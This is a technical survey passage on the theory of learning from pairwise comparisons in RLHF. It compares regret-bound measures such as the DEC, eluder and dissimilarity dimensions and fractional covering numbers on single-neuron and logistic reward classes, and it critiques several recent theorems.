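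More reliable raters would not help, because even a rater who always prefers the better response has to guess between two responses that earn nothing. More raters would not help either. In *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026) let M raters judge each pair and prove that, for linear rewards, the statistical part of the regret falls in proportion to 1/√M. Their lower bound uses a similar problem, in which one response beats a reference slightly more than half the time and all others beat it exactly half the time. Extra raters help there because the learner needs many labels to detect a small advantage. Here, the labels contain no information until the learner finds the hidden direction, so even a thousand raters per pair would leave the bound above unchanged.

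### The two learnable neurons

For the positive neuron without a bias, the earlier algorithm learned θ_j from the difference between the rewards of e_j and −e_j. A comparison of these two responses depends on exactly this difference, so the learner can test one coordinate of θ in a single round.

The DEC bound follows as it did for numerical scores. As in the other single-neuron bounds here, this is a direct calculation and not a published theorem. Let θ̄ be the vector whose j-th coordinate is the reward difference that the reference's win probability for (e_j, −e_j) implies. Let r be its length and Δ its distance from θ. The learner compares a random coordinate pair with probability q, and otherwise gives the greedy response θ̄/r twice, which reveals nothing but costs at most Δ²/(2r). The value of the game is at most

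Δ²/(2r) + q(r + Δ) − γqΔ²/(21d).

Choosing q = 21d/(γr), or 1 if this is larger than 1, gives

dec_γ ≤ 32d/γ.

For the negative neuron, the learner compares −e_j/4 with e_j/4. Both responses are on the sloping part of the reward for every θ, and their rewards differ by exactly 0.4θ_j. The same steps give

dec_γ ≤ 103d/γ.

The bounds for numerical scores were 6d/γ and 24d/γ. Since regret grows with the square root of the DEC constant, comparisons roughly double the regret bounds for the same estimation error. Both remain of order d√T up to logarithmic factors.

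Optimism also works with comparisons if only the responses a_t count toward the regret. All candidates in a class give the same reward at a = 0, which is 0 for the positive neuron and 0.8 for the negative one. If the learner compares every a_t with a = 0, the GEC is the same as for numerical scores, so it stays polynomial for both neurons.

If both responses count toward regret, always comparing with a = 0 makes the regret large. The learner can limit it by stopping after n comparisons and then repeating one of its n responses a_t, chosen at random. For the negative neuron, n = (dT)^(2/3) gives regret of order (dT)^(2/3), which is polynomial but worse than E2D's.

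Comparing with the previous response would take fewer resources, but the argument for the negative neuron doesn't cover this case. That argument leaves out candidates that predict too low a reward, but in a comparison, underestimating the old response's reward has the same effect as overestimating the new one's.

Posterior sampling also keeps its polynomial bounds when the learner compares its drawn response with a = 0 and only the drawn response counts toward the regret. The slope of the logistic function is at least 0.197 for differences between −1 and 1, so the information gain is at least 0.077 times the posterior variance of the reward. The earlier lower bound was twice the variance. The bound on the information ratio therefore rises from G/2 to about 13G, which makes the regret bound about five times as large.

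### When raters have strong preferences

These constants depend on rewards staying between 0 and 1. If rewards range from 0 to R, the slope of the logistic function can be as small as about e^(−R). Many regret bounds include a factor κ, the reciprocal of the smallest slope, which is about 150 for R = 5 and about 22,000 for R = 10. *Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation* has this factor in its regret bound, with R equal to the number of steps H. The paper gives κ = 2 for the logistic function, which cannot be right because the slope never exceeds 1/4, so κ is at least 4.

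The factor reflects a real loss of information when one response is clearly better. If a response wins 99.99% of the time, another win barely helps to determine how much better it is.

A learner that can choose both responses freely can avoid this loss. Suppose the positive neuron without a bias has reward R · relu(⟨θ, a⟩) with R ≥ 1. The learner compares e_j/R with −e_j/R instead of comparing e_j with −e_j. Their rewards again differ by θ_j, which lies between −1 and 1, where the logistic function is steep. The earlier calculation then gives a DEC of at most 32dR²/γ. The regret bound and the largest possible regret are both R times as large as before, so the bound is unchanged relative to the scale of the rewards. Shortening the exploratory responses also works for the negative neuron.

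An optimistic learner doesn't choose its responses this way. If it compares them with a = 0, the differences can be close to R, and its regret bound grows by a further factor of up to about e^(R/2). With real text, a learner can't shorten a response's embedding at will, but it can still look for pairs of similar quality.

### Information ratios for logistic rewards

Researchers have studied the effect of a steep logistic function most closely in the logistic bandit, where each response gets a like with probability σ(β⟨a, θ⟩) and a dislike otherwise. The same model describes a rater who compares every response with one fixed reference, if rewards are linear and a is the difference between the two feature vectors. Regret measures lost likes, or lost wins, instead of lost reward.

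In *On the Performance of Thompson Sampling on Logistic Bandits*, Dong, Ma and Van Roy (2019) compare earlier regret bounds, all of which grow as e^β, even though a larger β separates good responses from bad ones more clearly and ought to make learning easier. They looked for a bound on the information ratio that depends only on the geometry of the problem, and identified two relevant quantities.

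- The alignment α is the smallest value, over all possible θ, of the largest inner product ⟨a, θ⟩ that any response achieves.
- The fragility dimension η is the size of the largest set of parameters such that the best response for each one has a negative inner product with all the others. A response that is ideal under one of these parameters therefore gets more dislikes than likes under any other.

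Dong and colleagues state a Bayesian regret bound of order √(d · max(η, d) · T)/α for posterior sampling, up to logarithmic factors. The bound doesn't depend on β. If the responses and the parameters are the same set of unit vectors, then α = 1, and η is at most d + 1 because no more than d + 1 vectors can have pairwise negative inner products. A similar fact limited the GEC of the positive neuron without a bias. For any fixed α strictly between 0 and 1, η can be exponential in d. Dong and colleagues prove that no algorithm can then have regret that is polynomial in d and sublinear in T on every such problem.

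Gouverneur, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues (2024), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling for Logistic Bandits*, found two gaps in this work. The bound on the information ratio has a rigorous proof only for β < 2, with numerical evidence for larger values. The step from the ratio to regret relies on a theorem about a different ratio, for a compressed version of posterior sampling. Their own analysis replaces the entropy of the best response with that of θ rounded to a grid. They state that the information ratio is at most 4.5d/α² for every β, whatever the fragility dimension, and that regret is at most

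(3d/α) · √( T · log √(3 + 6βT/d) ).

For α < 1, this bound cannot be right, as a direct calculation shows. Take the vectors v_1, …, v_N in d − 1 dimensions from before, with pairwise inner products at most 1/2, and let

θ_i = (−√0.4, √0.6 v_i) and a_i = (√0.4, √0.6 v_i).

The inner product of θ_i and a_i is 0.2, but the inner product of θ_i and a_j is at most −0.4 + 0.6/2 = −0.1 when i ≠ j. The alignment is therefore 0.2. With d = 200 and β = 250, the right response almost always gets a like, while any other response gets one about once in 70 billion attempts.

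Every algorithm then has to search about 6 × 10¹⁰ responses one at a time. If all the θ_i are equally likely, it loses more than 960 million likes on average in the first billion rounds, whereas the stated bound is about 320 million. Gouverneur and colleagues argue that the logarithmic dependence on β makes their result compatible with the lower bound, but log β is only 5.5 in this example.

The counterexample doesn't affect the case α = 1, where every possible θ has a response that points exactly along it. In this case the regret bound has no factor of e^β, and with d = 200 and β = 10 it falls below T after about 2.4 million rounds.

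The logistic bandit is a one-neuron problem with a logistic activation instead of a ReLU. Lowering α below 1 can have the same effect here as a constant feature had on the positive neuron without a bias.

### Which coefficients recent theorems use

Between May 2025 and May 2026, at least five papers proved regret bounds for online learning from comparisons. None of the five states its bound in terms of a GEC, a DEC or an information ratio.

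*Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation* uses the Bellman eluder dimension of a "completed" class, which adds every average of candidates that could be a posterior mean. For linear rewards these averages are still linear, so the dimension stays of order d. For a one-neuron class, completion can add averages of a large number of neurons. Even a finite class can become very large when completed, because T binary comparisons have 2^T possible outcomes, each with its own posterior. The log covering number can then be as large as T · log 2, and the paper acknowledges that regret may be linear.

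*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* studies RLHF with a KL penalty of strength 1/η. The learner fits a reward function to past comparisons and follows the best regularized policy for it, without optimism. The penalty keeps this policy random enough to explore. Regret is of order e^η · D · log(|F|T/δ), where D is a form of eluder dimension for reward differences. The paper proves a similar result for general preferences, which need not come from any reward function. It does not evaluate D for any reward class, and its simulations use linear models with six fixed responses.

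*f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* extends the optimistic version of this result to other penalties, again with an eluder dimension for reward differences, which it evaluates only for linear rewards. Its second algorithm explores where small errors in the reward would change the policy most. The bound on this algorithm's loss after T rounds is of order d/T, where d is the number of parameters, and contains no eluder dimension. But the bound holds only in the limit of large T, and the paper doesn't specify how many rounds the learner needs before it applies, a number that must be exponential for a hidden direction and a weak penalty.

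*Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* allows cyclic preferences, in which a beats b, b beats c and c beats a. Bradley–Terry rewards cannot produce such cycles. The win probability depends on φ(a)ᵀΘφ(b), where φ gives known features and Θ is an unknown matrix with Θᵀ = −Θ. The paper's regret bounds involve the number of features d, the rank of Θ and a constant C_min that depends on how well the responses cover the feature space. One bound is of order d² · √(T/C_min) over T rounds, up to logarithmic factors.

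Shi and colleagues allow raters to be biased, as long as each rater's win probabilities deviate from the ideal ones by at most ω in total. For linear rewards of dimension d in a known environment, regret over K rounds with M raters is of order d(√(K/M) + ω). With a million rounds, four raters and ω = 100, the sum in brackets is 600. A learner that ignores the bias can have regret of order ω√K, which is 100,000 in this example. For general reward classes, the eluder dimension of differences between comparison functions replaces d.

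| Theorem | Coefficient | Classes with a computed value | Is a neural class among them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF*, May 2025 | Bellman eluder dimension of the completed class | Linear | No |
| *Greedy Sampling*, October 2025 | Eluder dimension of reward differences or preferences | None | No |
| *Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, February 2026 | Number of features, rank and C_min | Bilinear in known features | No |
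| Shi and colleagues, March 2026 | Eluder dimension of differences between comparison functions | Linear | No |
| *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, May 2026, optimistic algorithm | Eluder dimension of reward differences | Linear | No |
| *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, May 2026, second algorithm | Number of parameters | Smooth parametric classes, as T → ∞ | Not for any stated T |

### Why a general bound can be empty

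A theorem for "general function approximation" makes no assumption about the form of the reward function, so it applies to a transformer as much as to a linear function. The theorem can be this general because its bound includes a coefficient that accounts for all the difficulty of exploration. Unless someone computes that coefficient for a network, we can't use the theorem to calculate how many comparisons are enough for a network-based learner to do well.

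For a single neuron we can compute it. The coefficient in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* is the largest possible value of

Σ_t min{ 1, U_t² },

where U_t is the largest disagreement between two candidates about the t-th reward difference, divided by the square root of λ plus their total squared disagreement on earlier pairs. The constant λ > 0 prevents division by zero.

If each response in one of the earlier eluder sequences is compared with a = 0, then in all three one-neuron classes the candidate for that response disagrees with the truth by at least 0.2 on this pair and agrees with it on the earlier pairs. Every term in the sum is therefore 1 when λ is at most 0.04. With d = 200, the coefficient equals T for the first 6 × 10¹⁰ rounds. The regret bound is then e^η · T · log(|F|T/δ), up to a constant, which grows faster than T, although the bound's stated rate is log T.

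The same sequences make the eluder dimension of Shi and colleagues exponential. A reward difference of 0.2 changes the win probability by about 0.05, so each candidate's win probability still differs from the true one only on its own pair.

For the two learnable neurons, replacing the eluder dimension with the DEC for comparisons would turn a vacuous bound into one of order d√T. The same change would not help for transformers, because the rater still chooses with equal probability between two strings that each match the hidden string in at most three quarters of their positions. The DEC of the full class therefore remains exponential.

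## Other measures, and what no measure can do

A newer measure might seem to offer a way out where the GEC, the DEC and the information ratio are all exponential. No measure that bounds regret can do this. Suppose a theorem guarantees that some learner has regret of at most √(M · T · log|F|), where M is the new measure. For the hidden-string rewards, every learner has an expected regret of at least (T/2)(1 − T · e^(−d/8)) on some string. At T = e^(d/8)/2 this is at least T/4, and since log|F| = d log 2,

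M ≥ T/(16 · log|F|) = e^(d/8)/(32 · d · log 2).

For d = 200, M is at least 16 million. A theorem of a different form can move the exponential factor into an additive constant, or into the number of rounds before the theorem applies, but can't remove it. A measure that depends on the true reward function can be small for some functions in the class, but not for all.

Improvement is therefore possible only on learnable classes. One example is the positive neuron without a bias, where the GEC bound is of order d³ but the DEC shows that a factor of order d is enough.

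### The dissimilarity dimension

Brukhim, Pacchiano and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Model and Dimension for Interactive Estimation*, propose a measure that ignores how complicated rewards are far from the best response. Let α be a reward that the best response is sure to reach. The dissimilarity dimension at scale ε is the largest m for which there are candidates f_1, …, f_m, responses a_1, …, a_m and a number c ≤ α − ε such that

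f_i(a_i) ≥ α for every i, and

|f_j(a_i) − c| ≤ ε/√m for all i < j.

Each candidate predicts a reward of at least α for its own response, but nearly the same lower reward c for all the earlier responses. This pattern arises when a learner repeatedly tries responses that look good but earn about c, because every new candidate has to fit those low rewards and still predict a high reward for another response.

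The algorithm considers only candidates that predict at least α for some response. It picks the one with the smallest squared error on past scores and tries that response. If α is unknown, an optimistic version works instead. With high probability, regret is at most

1 + 12 · m^1.25 · √(C · T),

where m is the largest value of the dimension at any scale of 1/T or more, and C, which limits the in-sample error, is of order log(T|F|/δ). The eluder bound grows only as the square root of its dimension, so the new dimension has to be much smaller to give a better bound.

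The dissimilarity dimension is at most nine times the eluder dimension, up to a small change of scale, and can be far smaller. Brukhim and colleagues give an example in which the responses lie on a circle. The reward is linear on the half that contains the best response. On the other half it is zero except at N points, where it is ε or −ε, with the sign chosen independently at each point. The eluder dimension of this class is at least N, but its dissimilarity dimension is at most 16.

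For the reward relu(⟨θ, a⟩ − b) with α = 1 − b, they prove an upper bound of (4/√ε)^d whenever b ≤ 1 − ε. Their lower bound, of order (1/(2ε))^(d/2), covers only b = 1 − ε, where the highest possible reward is ε. With d = 200 and ε = 0.01, the lower bound is more than 10^169 and the upper bound is about 10^320. Our positive neuron has a bias of 1/2, so the lower bound applies to it only at ε = 1/2, where the bound is 1.

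For the other biases, greedy selection finds at least e^(db²/2) unit vectors with pairwise inner products of at most b. If θ_i and a_i both equal the i-th vector, candidate i assigns a reward of 1 − b to a_i and zero to the other responses, so the dissimilarity dimension is at least e^(db²/2) for every ε up to 1 − b. At b = 1/2 this bound is e^(d/8), so the dimension is exponential in d for the positive neuron with a bias, as it must be.

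For any fixed b > 0, the bound grows exponentially in d, but a small bias does little harm in moderate dimensions. With d = 200, the bound is about 500 for b = 1/4 and less than 3 for b = 0.1. At b = 0.1, a random response of length 1 activates the neuron about 8% of the time, so the learner soon finds the region where rewards are positive.

Direct calculation again shows that the dissimilarity dimension is polynomial for the two learnable neurons. For the negative neuron, candidate j gives every earlier response a reward close to c, which is below the maximum of 1, so its neuron is active at all of them and its predictions there are linear. Comparing each candidate with the next shows that the first m/9 responses form an eluder sequence for linear rewards. The dimension is therefore at most of order d log(1/ε).

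The positive neuron without a bias requires a small change to the definition. The definition doesn't require a_i to be the best response under f_i, so the neuron's eluder sequence satisfies it with α = 1/3 and c = 0, and the dimension is exponential. The change is to allow each candidate to appear only with its own best response, which is all that the optimistic learner uses. If c is large enough for every neuron to be active, the linear argument applies again. Otherwise the best responses have pairwise inner products of at most about 2/√m. As we saw for the GEC, the positive parts of the inner products of m unit vectors must average at least 1/(2d), so m is at most of order d².

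The resulting regret bounds are of order d^1.75 · √T for the negative neuron and d^3 · √T for the positive one, up to logarithmic factors. E2D achieves d · √T for both.

### The localised eluder dimension

The eluder dimension counts errors at every scale from ε upwards. In their work on logistic models, Bakhtiari and colleagues restrict it to small scales. A candidate's excess loss at a response is its expected loss there minus the true function's. With squared loss, this is the squared difference between the two functions' values. The localised eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence of responses such that, for some ω between ε and a limit σ, each response has a candidate whose excess loss exceeds ω there but totals at most ω on the earlier responses. Removing the limit σ gives the ordinary dimension.

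Localisation helps when the reward is an increasing function of ⟨θ, a⟩ whose slope varies a lot but never reaches zero. If a candidate's excess loss is small enough, its linear function must be close to the true one, and the slope is almost constant between the two. Let κ be the reciprocal of the smallest slope, and let M bound how quickly the slope changes relative to its size. If σ is at most 1/(4κM²), the localised dimension is at most of order d log(1/ε), with no factor of κ.

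The ordinary dimension has no such bound. For logistic models with weights of norm up to S, where S is at least 4, the exponential lower bound of Bakhtiari and colleagues is

((d − 1)/(4b)) · e^(b/4300), where b is the smaller of S (rounded down) and d − 1.

For d = 200, this is at most about 12, and it falls below 1 once S reaches 51. It exceeds d − 1 only when b is above about 53,000.

The new regret bound improves when the best response is almost perfect. Suppose that raters dislike the best response with probability η⋆, and that regret counts extra dislikes. The bound for the logistic model is then of order

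d√(S · η⋆ · T) + d²S² · e^S,

up to logarithmic factors. If η⋆ is one in 10,000, the leading term is a hundredth of what it would be for η⋆ = 1. In bounds based on the ordinary dimension, a factor that can be as large as e^S multiplies η⋆ under the square root, which can cancel the whole benefit. Localisation moves e^S into a term that barely grows with T.

None of the ReLU classes benefits from localisation, because the theorems require a positive slope everywhere and the definition itself does not help without one. In the eluder sequences for the three one-neuron classes, each candidate's in-sample error is exactly zero, so the sequences qualify at every scale. With squared loss, d = 200 and ε below 0.04, the localised dimension is at least 6 × 10¹⁰ in all three classes for every choice of σ.

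Smoothing the ReLU's kink doesn't solve the problem. The softplus function log(1 + e^(Mz))/M has a positive slope everywhere and, for M = 20, stays within 0.035 of the ReLU. But the input to the positive neuron with a bias can be as low as −3/2, where the softplus slope is about e^(−30). The theorem then requires σ to be below 10^(−16), and the regret bound contains a term proportional to 1/σ.

### The burn-in period of non-linear ridge bandits

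The additive term in the last bound comes from getting close to the truth, after which learning is easy. *Statistical Complexity and Optimal Algorithms for Non-linear Ridge Bandits* (Rajaraman, Han and colleagues, 2024) studies this initial phase for rewards of the form f(⟨θ, a⟩), where θ has length 1 and f is a known function that is either increasing or, like the square, even and increasing on positive inputs.

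In the initial phase, called the burn-in period, the learner looks for a response whose inner product with θ is at least a constant such as 1/2. A random response typically has an inner product of only about 1/√d, where f may be almost flat. Once the learner has a good enough response, it can treat the problem as linear, provided the slope of f is bounded above and below near 1. The remaining regret is of order d√T.

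In the earlier example of a cubic activation, the burn-in accounts for the d³ term in the best achievable regret. Regret grows linearly with T during the burn-in, then stays roughly level until T reaches about d⁴, when the d√T term becomes the larger of the two.

The lower bound limits how fast any learner can make progress. Let g(x) be the larger of |f(x)| and |f(−x)|, and define a sequence by

ε_{t+1}² = ε_t² + (c/d) · g(ε_t)²,

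starting from ε_1² = c · log(1/δ)/d, where c is a constant. If θ has a uniformly random direction, then with probability at least 1 − tδ, the inner products of the first t responses with θ stay within these limits. A learner can therefore improve quickly only when the rewards it sees are large.

For the positive neuron with a bias, g is zero up to 1/2, so the sequence stays at its starting value. That value is still below 1/2 when δ is exponentially small in d, which again gives the exponential lower bound. All of the difficulty with this neuron comes from the burn-in period.

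For the positive neuron without a bias, the slope is 1 at every positive input, and the burn-in takes at most about d² rounds. The theorems of Rajaraman and colleagues then imply that the best achievable regret is of order min(d√T, T), up to logarithmic factors, when θ has length 1. The direct DEC calculation gave an upper bound of the same order, so E2D's rate for this neuron is optimal up to logarithmic factors.

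For more strongly curved rewards, bounds based on the DEC can have the wrong power of d. E2D's guarantee uses only the total error of its regression method, which is of order d up to logarithmic factors. During the burn-in, rewards are about f(1/√d) in size, so a regression method that always predicted zero would have a total squared error of about T · f(1/√d)². This stays within the allowed error until T reaches d/f(1/√d)². For f(x) = x² this is d³ rounds, or 8 million when d = 200, while the best algorithm needs only about d², or 40,000. Rajaraman and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do better if it relies on the error guarantee alone. A particular regression method may still do better, but proving this would require using more than its total error.

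The lower bounds based on the DEC can also be loose, because their proofs compare only two reward functions at a time and so omit the difficulty of estimating θ among many possible directions. For x², the extra factor in the upper bound is of order d, so it doesn't affect whether the bound is polynomial. For the ReLU, d/f(1/√d)² is d², which is no more than is needed for linear rewards.

### The fractional covering number

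A more basic requirement for learning is that the learner can find a good response at all. Chen, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Assouad, Fano, and Le Cam with Interaction*, measure this with the fractional covering number, which an earlier version of the paper called the decision dimension:

N(F, Δ) = min over p, max over f in F, of 1 / P_{a∼p}[ f(a_f) − f(a) ≤ Δ ].

Here the learner picks p, a single distribution over responses, without any feedback. If N is 100, a random draw from the best p comes within Δ of the optimum at least 1% of the time, whichever function in F is true.

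A finite N is enough for learning because the learner can draw slightly more than N responses from p, one of which is probably good, and then treat them as unrelated options. Regret is then at most TΔ plus a term of order √(T · N), up to logarithmic factors. A finite N is also necessary when scores have Gaussian noise of variance 1, because each score provides at most a constant amount of information about the reward function, and finding a good response requires about log N in total. If N is infinite at some Δ > 0, no finite number of rounds is enough for every function in the class.

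Chen and colleagues conclude that a class is learnable from noisy scores exactly when N(F, Δ) is finite for every Δ > 0. The number of rounds needed for an average regret of Δ lies between about log N(F, 2Δ) and N(F, Δ/2)/Δ², up to logarithmic factors. No bound that depends only on N can improve on either one. The upper bound is tight for K unrelated responses, and the lower bound is nearly tight for linear rewards, where log N is at least of order d.

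This exponential gap is the difference that matters for neural rewards. If Δ is below 1/2, a response is within Δ of the optimum for a θ of length 1 when ⟨θ, a⟩ ≥ 1 − Δ, whether or not the positive neuron has a bias of 1/2. Shorter parameters are easier to cover. The classes with and without the bias therefore have the same fractional covering number at all these Δ, although only one is learnable in polynomially many rounds. The table gives the number of rounds needed for an average regret of 1/8 when d = 200.

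| Reward | Range from the fractional covering number | Result from other arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Positive neuron without a bias | 83 to about 10^94 | About 3 million, ignoring constants and logarithms |
| Positive neuron with a bias | 83 to about 10^94 | At least 54 billion |

Adding the DEC narrows the range for the number of rounds needed. This number is at least the larger of log N and the number given by the DEC. Under a mild growth condition, it is at most log N times the number given by the DEC of the convex hull. When the class is convex, the upper bound is at most about the square of the lower bound. Replacing log|F| with log N can also give a much smaller bound. For concave rewards, the logarithm of the covering number is exponential in d, but log N is only of order d, up to logarithmic factors.

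Taking the convex hull keeps the upper bound polynomial for the negative neuron but may greatly inflate it for the positive neuron without a bias, as with the adversarial version of the information ratio. Chen and colleagues show that the hull can't simply be dropped, because in some decision problems with hidden states the DEC of the original class is far too small.

The convex hull also determines whether learning is possible when an adversary can change the reward function in every round. Hanneke and Wang (2026) prove in *A Complete Characterization of Learnability for Adversarial Noisy Bandits* that a class is then learnable exactly when the generalized maximin volume of its hull, which is the reciprocal of the hull's fractional covering number, is positive at every scale.

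Networks with bounded weights meet both conditions. If every reward function in the class is L-Lipschitz on the ball, a grid of (1 + 2L/Δ)^d responses has a point within Δ/L of the best one, so N is at most the size of the grid. Averages of L-Lipschitz functions are also L-Lipschitz, so the same bound holds for the convex hull. All such networks are learnable in this sense, including those that need exponentially many rounds.

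### Measures that depend on finitely many responses

The VC dimension separates easy classes from hard ones in classification, where a class is learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite. *On the Hardness of Bandit Learning* (Brukhim, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2025) proves that no measure of the same kind can do this for bandits without noise, even for finite classes.

The result covers any measure that can be proved large from a finite list of responses and the rewards that candidates assign to them, as the eluder dimension can. The proof adds one response whose reward encodes the identity of the best response. Any list that proved the measure large is still available, so the measure stays large, but the learner now needs at most two queries. The cheating code defeats optimism for the same reason. The DEC avoids this problem because it minimizes over all distributions of responses,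 including those that try the added one.

Noise can make such a code useless. Brukhim and colleagues construct a class with infinitely many responses in which one query is enough without noise, but no finite number is enough with Gaussian noise of any positive variance. The informative reward needs a different value for each of infinitely many possibilities, so some of the differences are too small to detect. Any measure that characterizes learnability must therefore depend on the noise as well as the reward class.

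A small measure also doesn't imply that learning is computationally feasible. In another construction by Brukhim and colleagues, the reward of one response encodes a logical formula with n variables. If the formula has a solution, the reward of the response that corresponds to its first solution encodes the best response. Two queries therefore identify the best response, but the learner has to solve the formula between them. If a learner could always do this in time polynomial in n, then RP would equal NP, which most computer scientists believe to be false. Yet fitting a candidate to past scores, predicting scores online and maximizing any given candidate are all easy. Choosing the next response can therefore be intractable even when regression is fast and few rounds are enough.

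### Undecidable bandit classes

In *Bandit Learnability can be Undecidable*, Hanneke and Yang construct a class of reward functions on the real line for which the standard axioms of set theory (ZFC) neither prove nor disprove learnability from noiseless rewards. Here a class is learnable if, for every accuracy ε, some fixed number of queries is enough to find a response within ε of the optimum in expectation. They also prove that learnability is equivalent to the existence of an algorithm with sublinear regret, so whether such an algorithm exists for this class is undecidable too.

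The proof starts from an earlier undecidability result for EMX, a problem in which the learner sees samples from an unknown distribution and must choose, from a given family, a set with nearly the highest probability. Whether one such family is learnable depends on the size of the continuum, which ZFC doesn't determine. Hanneke and Yang translate this problem into a bandit in which some responses have rewards that encode samples from the distribution and others have rewards that depend on the exact probability of a set. The construction relies on exact rewards, so it doesn't contradict Chen and colleagues' characterization for noisy scores.

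The result doesn't apply to networks with bounded weights, because their rewards can't change arbitrarily between nearby responses. For a single neuron with slope at most 1 and d = 200, a grid of 21^200 responses (about 10^264) contains one within 0.1 of the optimum. A learner can find it by trying every point on the grid, and if the rewards are noisy, it can repeat each trial until the averages are accurate enough. This gives an explicit, finite number of rounds for every fixed accuracy, so the class is provably learnable in ZFC. The undecidable class has no such grid, since its reward functions need not be continuous. When responses are strings of at most 100 tokens, there are finitely many, so the learner can try them all without assuming anything about the rewards.
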